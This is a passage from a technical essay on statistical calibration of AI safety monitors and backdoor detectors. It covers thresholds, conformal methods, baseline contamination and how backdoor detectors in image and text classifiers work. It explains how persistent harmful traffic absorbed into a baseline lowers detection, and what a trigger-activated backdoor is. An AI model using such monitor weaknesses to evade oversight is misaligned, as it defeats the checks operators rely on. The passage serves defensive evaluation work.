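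| Harmful share of the window | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 50% |
| 1% | 30.3 | 10.4 | 61.6 | 44% |
| 5% | 31.5 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 23% |
| 10% | 33.0 | 13.5 | 73.4 | 9% |
| 20% | 36.0 | 15.6 | 82.9 | 1% |

The first row applies if the baseline comes from a clean period. In the other rows, a larger attack is harder to detect. The operator can't notice the problem from false alarms either, because the higher threshold also flags fewer benign conversations.

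Even if all four premises hold here, the correction has almost no effect. With 1,000 conversations in the window, it hardly changes the critical value, and a new critical value can't undo the shift in the baseline.

Changing the baseline works better. With 10% harmful traffic, replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and a median-based measure of spread lowers the threshold from 73.4 to 65.6 and raises the detection rate from 9% to 29%. This is still well below the 50% detection rate with a clean baseline.

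Letting the baseline move can make sense because benign use changes too. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which monitors with adaptive baselines detected four kinds of anomaly in AI agents faster than static thresholds did. But *From Noise to Signal* (2026), which is about network security, warns that statistical baselines work well for abrupt, short-lived anomalies and may lose sensitivity when the abnormal behavior persists. Both findings can hold, because a moving baseline gradually absorbs a persistent anomaly but has no time to absorb a sudden one. An operator could get some of the benefit of adapting, and keep some sensitivity to persistent anomalies, by ending the baseline window a week or two before the traffic under test. An attack that lasts longer than that delay would still enter the baseline.

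Published AI monitors that simulate their whole fitting procedure seem to be rare. The closest example is *Recursive Governance* (2026), which measures how far the behavior of simulated AI agents has drifted. It sets its thresholds from 1,000 bootstrap samples that match the monitor's real procedure, with 100 calls to each agent. An earlier null distribution, based on split halves, didn't match that procedure and gave a threshold of 0.126 for one group of agents, compared with about 0.052 from the matched one. Switching to the lower threshold changed the monitor's warning about one deliberately drifted agent from mild to serious. With the matched thresholds, all seven drifting agents exceeded their limits by factors of 3.3 to 8.3. These drifts were large and artificial, so the experiment gives little evidence about subtle ones.

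### Comparing a model's classes with one another

A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a model and can set off with a trigger. For example, an image classifier might work normally but label any picture with a small white square in the corner as a truck. Someone who downloads such a model often has no clean version to compare it with, so detectors compare the model's output classes with each other.

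Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced an influential method of this kind. For each class, the computer searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model choose that class. A backdoor works as a shortcut, so its target class should need an unusually small change. The detector measures how unusual each size $x$ is with

$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{\lvert x-\text{median}\rvert}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

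where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator estimate the standard deviation if the sizes are normal. The detector flags classes below the median with an index over 2.

Wang, Yao and colleagues describe a value with an index over 2 as having more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. In fact, about 5% of ordinary normal values lie that far from the median, and 2.3% lie that far below it. The detector also looks at every class. Even if the true median and spread were known, a clean model with ten classes would have at least one flagged class with probability

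$$1-0.977^{10}\approx 21\%$$

A cutoff of 2.57 would bring this down to 5%. The correct cutoff is probably higher, although all ten classes took part in the fit, which might suggest that Lilliefors's correction would lower it. The median and MAD ignore how far out the extreme values lie, and an MAD from only ten values is noisy and tends to be too small. A simulation that refits the median and MAD to each simulated sample would find the correct cutoff.

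In the original experiments, every clean model had an index below 2, so no problem appeared. One of these models recognized 1,283 faces. If its sizes had been normally distributed, about 29 classes would have crossed the cutoff, so the sizes clearly weren't normal. In the backdoored version of this model, the detector wrongly flagged 23 classes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, did find false alarms when they ran four versions of Neural Cleanse on 25 clean ten-class models. The four versions flagged 4%, 16%, 24% and 28% of the models, roughly in line with the expected 21%.

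Xiang and colleagues' detector measures the smallest change for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes and takes reciprocals, so that suspicious pairs have large values. It then fits a Gamma distribution as the null, leaving out the nine largest values because an attack on one target class can affect up to nine pairs. It fits the other 81 as values from the part of a Gamma distribution below the smallest omitted value. Finally, it calculates the probability that the largest of 90 values from the fitted distribution would be at least as large as the largest one observed.

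This experiment also measured masking directly. At a nominal level of 5%, the detector found 92%, 92% and 100% of the backdoored models in three groups. When Xiang and colleagues instead fitted the null distribution to all 90 values, these rates fell to 48%, 44% and 52%.

The detector still computes its p-values as if the fitted Gamma distribution were known. Its main version flagged none of the 25 clean models, even at a nominal level of 20%, where one would expect five. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to clean models having fewer high values than a Gamma distribution predicts. The calculation also assumes that the 90 values are independent, although many pairs share a class.

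Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, simplified the procedure. For each class, they compute the largest margin by which the model's score for that class can exceed its scores for all the others. They leave out the largest of these values, fit an ordinary Gamma distribution to the rest, and calculate a p-value for the largest. They state that this p-value is uniform for a clean model, but they don't account for the effects of fitting the distribution or leaving out the largest value.

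The exponential distribution, the simplest kind of Gamma distribution, shows how much this could matter. For ten exponential values, the probability that the largest makes up more than a share $x$ of their total is

$$10(1-x)^9-45(1-2x)^9+\cdots$$

with only the terms whose bracket is positive. If the true mean is known, the largest of ten values exceeds 5.28 times the mean in 5% of clean models. The table shows what happens if the detector uses an estimated mean instead.

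| Source of the mean | False alarm rate with the cutoff at 5.28 | Correct 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | 5% | 5.28 |
| All ten values | 1.2% | 4.45 |
| The nine smallest values | 16% | 7.21 |

Including the suspect value in the fit requires a lower cutoff, as in Lilliefors's table, and leaving it out requires a higher one. With the correct cutoffs, the two detectors flag the same models, because both test whether the largest value is more than 44.5% of the total. So in this simple case the correction completely undoes the masking. It can't when several suspect values inflate the fit together, as in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, though a refitted cutoff would probably have recovered part of their loss.

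The real detector also fits the shape of the Gamma distribution, so its error will differ from the 16%. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, it flagged 4 of 30 clean ten-class models and 3 of 70 clean models with more classes. These samples are too small to show whether the actual rate is 5% or two or three times that.

Other detectors also leave suspect values out of the fit. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) leaves out more than one value, because a single attack can make several abnormally large. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends MM-BD's approach to language models that sort text into categories. When there are at least five categories, it leaves out the largest value and computes a p-value from the rest, again without refitting. In the main test with seven categories, one version of the detector flagged one of ten clean models and another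 flagged two of ten.

Language models present an additional difficulty because some ordinary words push the classification strongly towards one category. For example, "awful" makes a model classify a film review as negative even when the model has no backdoor. A version of the detector that didn't adjust for this flagged all ten clean models and correctly identified none of the backdoors.

With only two categories, excluding the larger value leaves one, which is not enough to fit a distribution, so Li and colleagues use a fixed cutoff. They choose the detector's other settings by running it on 20 copies of the suspect model, ten fine-tuned on clean examples and ten given a known backdoor. This comes close to simulating the whole procedure without assuming any family of distributions. But if the original model has a backdoor, its "clean" copies may still have it.

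## Thresholds taken from ranked benign scores

Most developers set a monitor's threshold without fitting a distribution to the scores. They run the monitor on benign conversations, rank the scores and put the threshold near the top, as Anthropic did with WildChat. Lilliefors's correction doesn't apply, because there is no fitted distribution and developers use the threshold on new conversations. But the threshold still depends on which conversations were in the calibration data, so the true false alarm rate is usually a little higher or lower than the measured one. The size of this error follows a known distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores.

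### How far the true rate can be from the measured one

Suppose the developer of the homework monitor collects 1,000 benign scores and sets the threshold at the eleventh highest. Ten scores exceed it, so the measured false alarm rate is 1%. The developer chose the threshold to produce this rate, so the rate can't be used to check the threshold.

If a new conversation is benign and exchangeable with the other 1,000, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold if it takes one of the top eleven places, so the expected false-positive rate is 11/1,001, or 1.10%.

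This is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The spread around it can be found by replacing each benign score with the probability that a new benign conversation would score higher. If the conversations are independent and no scores tie, these probabilities are random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as they were for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. The highest score gets the smallest probability, and the probability for the eleventh highest score is the true false alarm rate at the threshold.

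The true rate therefore behaves like the eleventh smallest of 1,000 uniform random numbers. It exceeds some rate $p$ only if at most ten of those numbers fall below $p$. With $n$ scores, of which $r$ lie above the threshold, this gives

$$P(\text{true rate}>p)=\sum_{j=0}^{r}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

This is the upper tail of a beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $n-r$, whose mean is $(r+1)/(n+1)$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the result from uniform random numbers in the same way, and notes that it is only a bound when scores tie.

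When ten of 1,000 benign scores are above the threshold, the formula gives a 58% probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds 1%. In nine calibration sets out of ten, the true rate lies between 0.62% and 1.69%. For the homework monitor, the lower rate corresponds to a threshold of 55.0 and a detection rate of 69%, and the higher rate to a threshold of 51.2 and a detection rate of 81%.

The relative size of the error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of calibration scores above the threshold, and the number below it hardly matters. A 1% threshold from 1,000 scores and a 0.1% threshold from 10,000 scores both have ten scores above them, so both have a typical error of about 30%. If Anthropic took its 0.1% threshold from 10,000 WildChat conversations, the refusal rate of 0.073% on its own traffic could easily be due to chance. If it used all of the million or so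 conversations, the typical error would be only 3%, and the lower rate would mean that its traffic differs from WildChat.

A developer who knew that benign scores were normally distributed could fit a mean and standard deviation and get an equally precise 1% threshold from about a quarter as many scores as ranking needs. Few developers know whether the tail is normal, so the extra scores are usually worth collecting.

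### Two corrections with different guarantees

The simplest correction is to require the expected true rate to meet the target. If $\hat R$ is the share of calibration scores above the threshold and $\alpha$ is the target, the rule is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Since $\hat R$ is $r/n$, the left side is just $(r+1)/(n+1)$, the mean of the beta distribution. Statisticians know this as a conformal method, a name for procedures that use only the rank of a new case among earlier ones. It is equivalent to giving each new conversation the p-value

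$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{n+1}$$

and raising an alarm when $p\le\alpha$. The formula is the one for simulated p-values, with real benign scores in place of simulated ones, and the extra 1 is there for the same reason.

The other correction limits the probability of choosing a threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds the target. The developer picks a confidence level, such as 95%, and finds the largest $r$ for which the binomial sum above, evaluated at the target rate, is at most 5%. Statisticians have used limits of this kind since Samuel Wilks's work on tolerance limits in the 1940s. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) explains that a conformal method, once its scoring model is trained, applies Wilks's procedure to the calibration scores.

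With 1,000 benign scores and a target of 1%, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Scores above the threshold | Average true rate | Probability that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Control on average | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Control with 95% confidence | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

If 100 companies each calibrate a monitor on their own 1,000 conversations, using a rule that controls the false alarm rate only on average, their rates will average 1%, but about 46 companies will exceed 1%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) object in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that control on average gives little assurance to a company with only one calibration set. Under the stricter rule, about three companies would exceed 1%.

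The stricter rule lowers the detection rate. Moving the homework monitor from a 1% to a 0.5% false alarm rate raises its threshold from 53.3 to 55.8 and reduces detection from 75% to 66%. Controlling the false alarm rate on average seems good enough if the developer recalibrates often, because the errors of successive thresholds tend to cancel out. A threshold that stays in place for a year has the same error all year, so the guarantee is more likely to justify the lower detection rate.

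Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, brought the binomial rule to machine learning classifiers. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 normal cases and 500 abnormal ones. Normal cases had a mean score of 0 and abnormal ones a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. In each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the normal cases. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averaged the error over five separate parts of the data, did no better. With 500 normal cases, the binomial rule sets the threshold so that 16 of them score above it instead of 25, and at least 95% of thresholds set this way meet the target.

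### How many benign cases a threshold needs

With too few calibration cases, no threshold can satisfy the rules. The strictest choice based on ranks is the highest calibration score, which leaves $r=0$. The binomial sum then has a single term, $(1-\alpha)^n$, and for this to be at most $\delta$ (one minus the confidence level) the developer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| Target | Minimum for control on average | Minimum for 95% confidence |
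|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

For small targets, the last column is about three divided by the target. Tong and colleagues also give figures of 45 and 29 for two other settings, but they swap them. By their formula, a 5% target at 90% confidence needs 45 cases, and a 10% target at 95% confidence needs 29.

A developer with only the minimum of 2,995 benign scores gets a poor threshold. The highest score sets the threshold, and the average true rate is 0.033%, a third of the 0.1% target. At that rate the homework monitor would detect 34% of harmful conversations, compared with 46% at 0.1%. More data recovers most of the lost detection. With 10,000 scores, the 95% rule allows four above the threshold, rather than the ten an uncorrected threshold would have. With 100,000 scores it allows 83 rather than 100, and with a million, 947 rather than 1,000.

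The same formula applies to harmful cases. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of a given kind of attack needs at least 59 independent examples of it. Harmful examples are often harder to collect than benign ones, so this minimum may be the harder one to meet. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) deals with a similar shortage in a medical dataset with only 31 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer. It avoids the minimum by assuming the measurements follow normal distributions. The threshold then depends on the assumed shape of the tail, which 31 cases are too few to check.

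### A simulated bound for every threshold

The binomial rule requires the developer to fix the target rate before looking at the scores, but people often look at a range of thresholds and then pick one. Bates and colleagues provide a guarantee that covers this case. Their method is the closest to Lilliefors's among those that assume no family of distributions.

They look for a list of upper limits $b_1\le b_2\le\dots\le b_n$, one for each possible threshold. If the threshold is the $i$-th highest benign score, $b_i$ is the limit for its true false alarm rate. The simulation works like this:

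1. Start with a candidate list of limits.
2. Draw $n$ uniform random numbers, sort them, and check whether the $i$-th smallest is above $b_i$ for any $i$.
3. Repeat this many times to find the share of samples that stay below all their limits.
4. Adjust the limits until that share is the chosen confidence level, say 90%.

The developer can then choose any threshold and look up its limit. With 90% confidence, all the limits hold at once, so the reason for choosing a particular threshold doesn't matter. The guarantee covers only false alarms, not a detection rate that influenced the choice. Bates and colleagues report that the simulation takes a few seconds on a personal computer for 10,000 calibration cases.

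The results of Lilliefors's simulation don't depend on the true mean and standard deviation, but they do depend on the shape of the distribution. Thresholds taken from ranked scores use only the ranks, so the error calculation doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores at all. Bates and colleagues also have no curve to refit, so their limits allow for the full error of the calibration sample.

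In that respect, the method of Bates and colleagues is closer to Massey's table, which a developer could also use for this purpose. For 1,000 scores, the 10% critical value of $D$ is about 0.039, so with 90% confidence the true rate at every threshold is within 3.9 percentage points of the measured one. That margin is too wide for a 1% target. It is the same at every threshold, although deviations in the far tail are always small. Bates and colleagues use limits that narrow towards the tail. With the threshold at the highest of 1,000 scores, one version gives an upper limit of 0.46% on the true rate.

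That version comes from the generalized Simes inequality and needs no simulation. At each point, the simulated limits use the lower of the Simes limit and a curve from large-sample theory. This combination matters most with plenty of data. For a single conversation, the Simes limits reduce a nominal level of 1% to an effective level of at most 0.75%, however many calibration cases there are, whereas the reduction from the simulated limits shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes nonconform, a software package that offers the Simes, simulated and large-sample versions.

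Developers who choose a threshold after seeing the scores must accept a higher upper limit on the true rate. If the threshold is the 25th highest of 1,000 scores, the expected true rate is 2.5%. A developer who had picked this threshold in advance could be 90% confident that the rate was below 3.1%, by the binomial rule. The Simes limit, which holds for all thresholds at once, is 3.8%. For a target of 1% at the same confidence, the binomial rule allows five scores above the threshold and the Simes limits allow three.

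### Many conversations and one calibration set

An operator may want to know whether last night's traffic was unusual as a whole, not just whether each conversation was. Fisher's combination test, a standard way to pool p-values, adds up their logarithms and compares the total with a chi-square distribution. The test assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration scores. If the calibration set happens to contain too few high scores, every conversation that night looks slightly more suspicious than it should.

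Bates and colleagues calculate that, in large samples with three times as many new conversations as calibration cases, a test at a nominal level of 5% rejects a normal night 20.5% of the time. For a tenth of calibration sets, it rejects at least 72% of the time. Their formula gives an overall rejection rate of 12% with equal numbers and 5.3% with 30 times as many calibration cases as new conversations. Charpentier's split samples had the same problem, although his reference was a fitted curve rather than a list of ranked scores.

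The number of calibration scores also limits which conversations an operator can pick out of a batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, study the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among all alarms below a chosen level $\alpha$. For a batch of $m$ cases, it finds the largest $k$ at which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the $k$ cases with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 1/1,001. In a batch of 1,000 conversations at a level of 10%, the procedure therefore flags either at least ten conversations or none.

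If the batch contains five harmful conversations that all score far above every benign one, the procedure will still miss them unless at least five benign conversations also happen to score above the whole calibration set. Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate that it finds only 3.1% of the harmful conversations on average. If there are ten harmful conversations, it finds all of them. More calibration data can help the procedure find the five, but a better monitor can't. The Simes adjustment makes the shortage of calibration data worse because it raises the smallest possible p-value by a factor of more than four.

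### Scores that tie

A language model asked to rate how suspicious a text is tends to answer in round numbers. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. On almost 40,000 emails, Claude gave only 11 different answers and GPT-4o only 10. With so few distinct scores, only a few thresholds give different results, and their false alarm rates are far apart.

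Bista and colleagues compared a threshold tuned on validation data with a conformal threshold set on 2,000 separate benign emails, using a target of 1%. They also trained BERT, a small language model, which produced 1,176 different scores with few ties.

| Scores from | False alarms, tuned threshold | False alarms, conformal | Detection, tuned threshold | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
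| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The finite-sample correction is too small to explain the improvement for Claude. With 2,000 benign emails, it lowers the number of emails permitted above the threshold from 20 to 19. Chance can't explain the 4.0% either. The validation data held 1,705 benign emails, and if the true rate were 4%, about 68 of them would have been above the threshold instead of the permitted 17. The more likely cause is the handling of ties, or some difference between the validation and test emails. The conformal p-value counts every calibration score at least as high as the new one, so it always includes all tied scores. A tuning procedure will overshoot the permitted rate if it counts only the emails strictly above a value but also flags the emails at that value.

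Counting ties in full keeps the false alarm rate below the target, sometimes far below. For GPT-4o, the next available false alarm rate was 0.1%, and the monitor lost more than a third of its detections. Finer scores help more than any rule for choosing the threshold. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times with some randomness and averaged the answers, they got 105 different scores, a false alarm rate of 0.5% and a detection rate of 73.2%.

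### Both rules on language model outputs

Schirmer and colleagues tested two ways of controlling the false-alarm rate, on average and with stated confidence, on monitors that score an output repeatedly as a model writes it. The developer ranks only the most suspicious score from each calibration conversation, so it doesn't matter how strongly the scores within a conversation depend on one another.

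To control the error rate at a chosen confidence level, they used a general inequality, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, instead of the exact binomial sum. The bound is slightly stricter than necessary for counts of false alarms. With 1,000 cases, a 1% false-alarm target and 95% confidence, it allows three scores above the threshold, while the binomial sum allows four.

One experiment used MATH, a set of mathematics problems of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A third model rated every step of each solution, and the monitor had to flag wrong solutions but not correct ones. The other experiments used conversations in which Anthropic's red-teamers attacked a language model, and FineHarm, a set of single exchanges. Meta's Llama Guard classifier scored the conversations, and a small model trained for FineHarm scored the exchanges.

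Both rules kept false alarms within their guarantees on all the datasets. The rule that controls false alarms on average has a lower threshold and, as expected, detected more of the wrong solutions. The quality of the scores mattered much more than the choice of rule. On FineHarm the monitors detected almost every harmful output, but with Llama Guard's scores on the red-team conversations they detected less than 80%. In another test on Mistral's solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the step ratings with the probabilities that Mistral had assigned to its words. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%. That test used target false alarm rates of 5% to 50%, so its results are weak evidence about production monitors that aim for 0.1%.

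The rival method in these experiments, e-valuator, estimates at each step how much more common the scores so far are among failures than among successes. One version raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a fixed limit, which would keep the false alarm rate within its target if the ratio were known exactly. On Mistral's solutions, the false alarm rate exceeded the targets of 5% and 10%, plausibly because the limit makes no allowance for errors in the estimated ratio. A second version sets its limit by ranking the highest ratio from each of a separate set of successful cases, and its false alarm rate stayed within the targets.

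### Deciding when to call a stronger monitor

Anthropic's two-stage systems pass suspicious conversations from a monitor that uses little compute to a better one. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for this step with the binomial rule. Its first stage is a probe on a small model's activations. A second probe predicts how much a stronger monitor would improve the answer, and the system calls that monitor when the prediction exceeds the threshold.

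The developer can set a budget, such as calling the stronger monitor on at most 30% of inputs. Pona and colleagues test candidate thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that make the fewest calls. For each one, they ask whether a true call rate above 30% could plausibly have produced so few calls in the calibration data. They stop at the first threshold where it could. This stopping rule lets each test use the full 10% error level, with no correction for testing many thresholds. Over 500 random splits of the data, the chosen threshold exceeded the budget in 8.6% of splits with a strong second monitor and 6.6% with a weak one. These rates fell to 3.0% and 4.0% when Pona and colleagues first removed thresholds that made extra calls without improving the results.

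They also reversed the problem, requiring an accuracy of at least 80% with as few calls as possible. This is harder because the calibration data now needs correct labels. The table compares their tested thresholds with thresholds that merely had an error rate of at most 20% on the same data.

| | Tested threshold | Untested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Splits that missed the accuracy target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
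| Splits in which the method found a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of inputs sent to the stronger monitor | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The untested thresholds missed the target almost half the time, much like the uncorrected ones in Tong and colleagues' simulation. The tested thresholds were more reliable but needed more than twice as many calls, and in a third of the splits no threshold passed. The test used about 555 labelled cases, so a threshold needed an observed error rate of 17.7% or less for the developer to be 90% confident that the true rate was below 20%, and the cascade often couldn't get its error rate that low.

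### Calibrating each prompt against its own paraphrases

Each threshold so far applies to every conversation, so a group of unusual but innocent users can have a much higher false alarm rate than the average. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi gives each prompt its own threshold, using paraphrases of the prompt as the calibration cases. If the prompt is benign and exchangeable with its paraphrases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so the conformal p-value is valid for that prompt individually.

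Punjabi tested five moderation classifiers, including OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 4, on 150 benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections built to identify monitors that flag innocent requests. With their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged 5% to 92% of the benign paraphrases. After calibration, they flagged 11% to 23%. Calibration also lowered the range of detection rates on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 36–100% to 10–42%.

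Four of the five classifiers detected only 10% to 14% of harmful prompts, no better than their false alarm rates on benign prompts, so an alarm from them at these thresholds gives almost no evidence that a prompt is harmful. The method makes this likely because a paraphrase of a harmful request is also harmful, so a good classifier gives both a high score and the original doesn't stand out. With nine paraphrases per prompt, for example, the original would rank highest one time in ten by chance, whether it was harmful or not. Llama Guard 4 still detected 42%, which Punjabi treats as a sign that its scores depend on the wording of a request as well as its meaning.

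The p-values are valid for testing whether a prompt scores unusually high among prompts with the same meaning, but a monitor for harmful content has to test whether it scores unusually high among benign prompts. That test needs calibration data that are benign even when the prompt under test is harmful, and paraphrases of a harmful prompt are also harmful.

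## Thresholds chosen and scored on the same evaluation data

Developers learn nothing by measuring a threshold's false alarm rate on the benign conversations they used to set it. If they chose the threshold because it separated harmful conversations from benign ones well, the separation they measure on those same conversations will be too high. A test of whether that separation is real needs a higher critical value, whereas Lilliefors's test needed a lower one.

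### A false alarm rate that cannot vary

Suppose the homework monitor is broken and gives every conversation a random number between 0 and 100. With the threshold at the eleventh highest of 1,000 benign scores, ten of the 1,000 still exceed it. The measured false alarm rate is therefore 1%, the same as for the working monitor. It would also be 1% if all 1,000 conversations came from one chemistry class.

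No corrected critical value can fix this check. A simulation that refits the threshold in each round would draw 1,000 new scores, set the threshold at the eleventh highest, and again count ten scores above it. Every simulated value would equal the real one, so the p-value would always be 1. Fitting a bell curve removes part of the variance of the gap between the sample and the curve, but setting a threshold by rank removes all of it at the threshold, which is the only point this check uses.

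Anthropic's 0.1% flag rate on WildChat is also a chosen setting, so it is not evidence of how good the classifiers are. Anthropic did measure the refusal rates on its own traffic.

The detection rate at such a threshold is also a valid measurement, provided that the harmful examples were not used to choose the threshold or train the monitor. With 100 harmful conversations and a true detection rate of 75%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

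To check the false alarm rate, the developer needs new benign conversations, and the check has to allow for sampling error in both the new set and the set used to choose the threshold. If the true rate were exactly 1%, 16 or more flags among 1,000 new conversations would occur slightly less than 5% of the time. But the developer chose the threshold from only 1,000 scores, so 16 or more flags occur about 16% of the time even when nothing has changed. The correct 5% critical value is 20 flags.

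### The best threshold for a useless monitor

Suppose the developer has ten labelled conversations and a score unrelated to harm. The five harmful conversations happen to score 47, 44, 38, 28 and 19, and the five benign ones 41, 35, 31, 24 and 13. The developer tries several thresholds and looks for the largest separation, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate (Youden's index).

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Separation |
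|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40 points |
| 40 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20 points |
| 36 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 points |
| 30 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 points |
| 20 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 points |

A threshold of 43 catches two of the five harmful conversations with no false alarms, a separation of 40 points. If the score is useless, all 252 ways to divide the ten ranks between five harmful and five benign conversations are equally likely, and in 120 of them the best threshold achieves at least 40 points. The best threshold for a useless score has an average separation of 31 points, whereas any threshold fixed in advance has an average of zero.

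The best separation is the largest vertical distance, in one direction, between the staircase for the benign scores and the staircase for the harmful ones. It is therefore a version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic that compares two samples. With $n_H$ harmful and $n_B$ benign cases, the probability that a useless monitor reaches a best separation of at least $d$ is, in large samples,

$$\exp\!\left(-2d^2\,\frac{n_H\,n_B}{n_H+n_B}\right)$$

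With 100 cases of each kind, the 5% critical value is about 17 points if the developer searches for the best threshold, but only about 12 if the threshold is fixed in advance at the middle of the scores. A developer who searches but uses the 12-point critical value will declare about a quarter of useless monitors effective. Searching multiplies the critical value by 1.49, whereas fitting a bell curve multiplies the critical value of $D$ by 0.65.

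Adding benign cases helps little when harmful ones are scarce. With 100 harmful and 10,000 benign cases, the critical value is still about 12 points.

### Maximally selected chi-square statistics

A separation of 40 points is more surprising when the monitor flags two conversations in ten than when it flags four, because a threshold in the middle has more random variation. The chi-square statistic for a two-by-two table takes this into account. If $J$ is the separation and $q$ is the share of all cases above the threshold, it equals

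$$\chi^2=\frac{J^2}{q(1-q)\left(\frac{1}{n_H}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}$$

In the example, this gives 2.5 for a threshold of 43 and 1.7 for a threshold of 36.

For a threshold fixed in advance, the 5% critical value of the chi-square statistic is 3.84. In *Maximally Selected Chi Square Statistics*, Miller and Siegmund (1982) calculated large-sample significance levels and tabulated critical values for when the analyst instead chooses the cutpoint that maximizes the statistic. The analyst has to leave out extreme cutpoints, because $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of scores below the cutpoint, is close to zero there and the maximum would otherwise keep growing with the sample size. If the search covers the middle 80% of the scores, the critical value rises to about 9.3.

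*Maximally Selected Rank Statistics* (Lausen and Schumacher, 1992) extended the idea to statistics based on ranks. Medical researchers needed this because they often divide patients into groups with high and low levels of a tumor marker, choosing the cutpoint that gives the smallest p-value for a difference in survival.

Douglas Altman, a medical statistician, campaigned against that practice. In a 1994 paper he and three co-authors described its dangers, which Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, summarized for cancer researchers. The false positive rate is about 40% instead of 5%, and a reported p-value of 0.002 is really worth about 0.05. The 1994 paper also supplied a correction. Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, give it for a search that leaves out 10% of the values at each end:

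$$p_{\text{corrected}}=-1.63\,p_{\min}\,(1+2.35\ln p_{\min})$$

The formula holds for smallest p-values between 0.0001 and 0.1. It corrects a smallest p-value of 0.05 to 0.49, which suggests a false positive rate nearer 50% than 40%. The rate would be lower in small samples, which have fewer distinct cutpoints. *A Simulation Study Comparing Different Statistical Approaches* (2019) also found a rate of about 50% in a search for the cutoff that best identifies patients who benefit from a treatment.

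When Altman applied the correction to a breast cancer study, the p-values for two markers rose from 0.0224 to 0.29 and from 0.0028 to 0.06. The study had called the second marker the strongest predictor of relapse, ahead of established predictors, but it had not searched for the best cutpoints for the established ones.

The practice is still in use. Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026), in *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, deliberately reproduced it to examine an earlier claim that the activity of the gene TMEM164 predicts survival with a brain tumor. Their best cutpoint divided patients into two groups whose death rates differed by a factor of 1.83, with a p-value of 0.0041. Correcting for the search over cutpoints raised the p-value to 0.094. When they analyzed the gene's activity as a continuous measurement, with no cutpoint, they found no association with survival that was consistent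 across three patient cohorts.

Searching over many markers as well as many cutpoints makes chance findings even more likely. Chalkidou and colleagues took the survival times of 21 cancer patients and replaced their scan measurements with 100 columns of random numbers. Ten of the 100 came out as significant predictors of survival. A monitor's developer runs a similar search when trying many prompts or probe designs, each with its own best threshold.

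### How much a search flatters a good monitor

Few developers seriously doubt that their monitor is better than chance, but they want to know its detection rate. Searching for a threshold on the same data used to score the monitor makes that rate look too high as well. Statisticians call the excess "optimism".

In *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values*, Leeflang and colleagues (2008) simulated studies that chose the best cutoff and scored it on the same data. When sensitivity (the detection rate) and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate) were both truly 84%, the studies estimated them at about 90% with 40 participants and 86% with 200.

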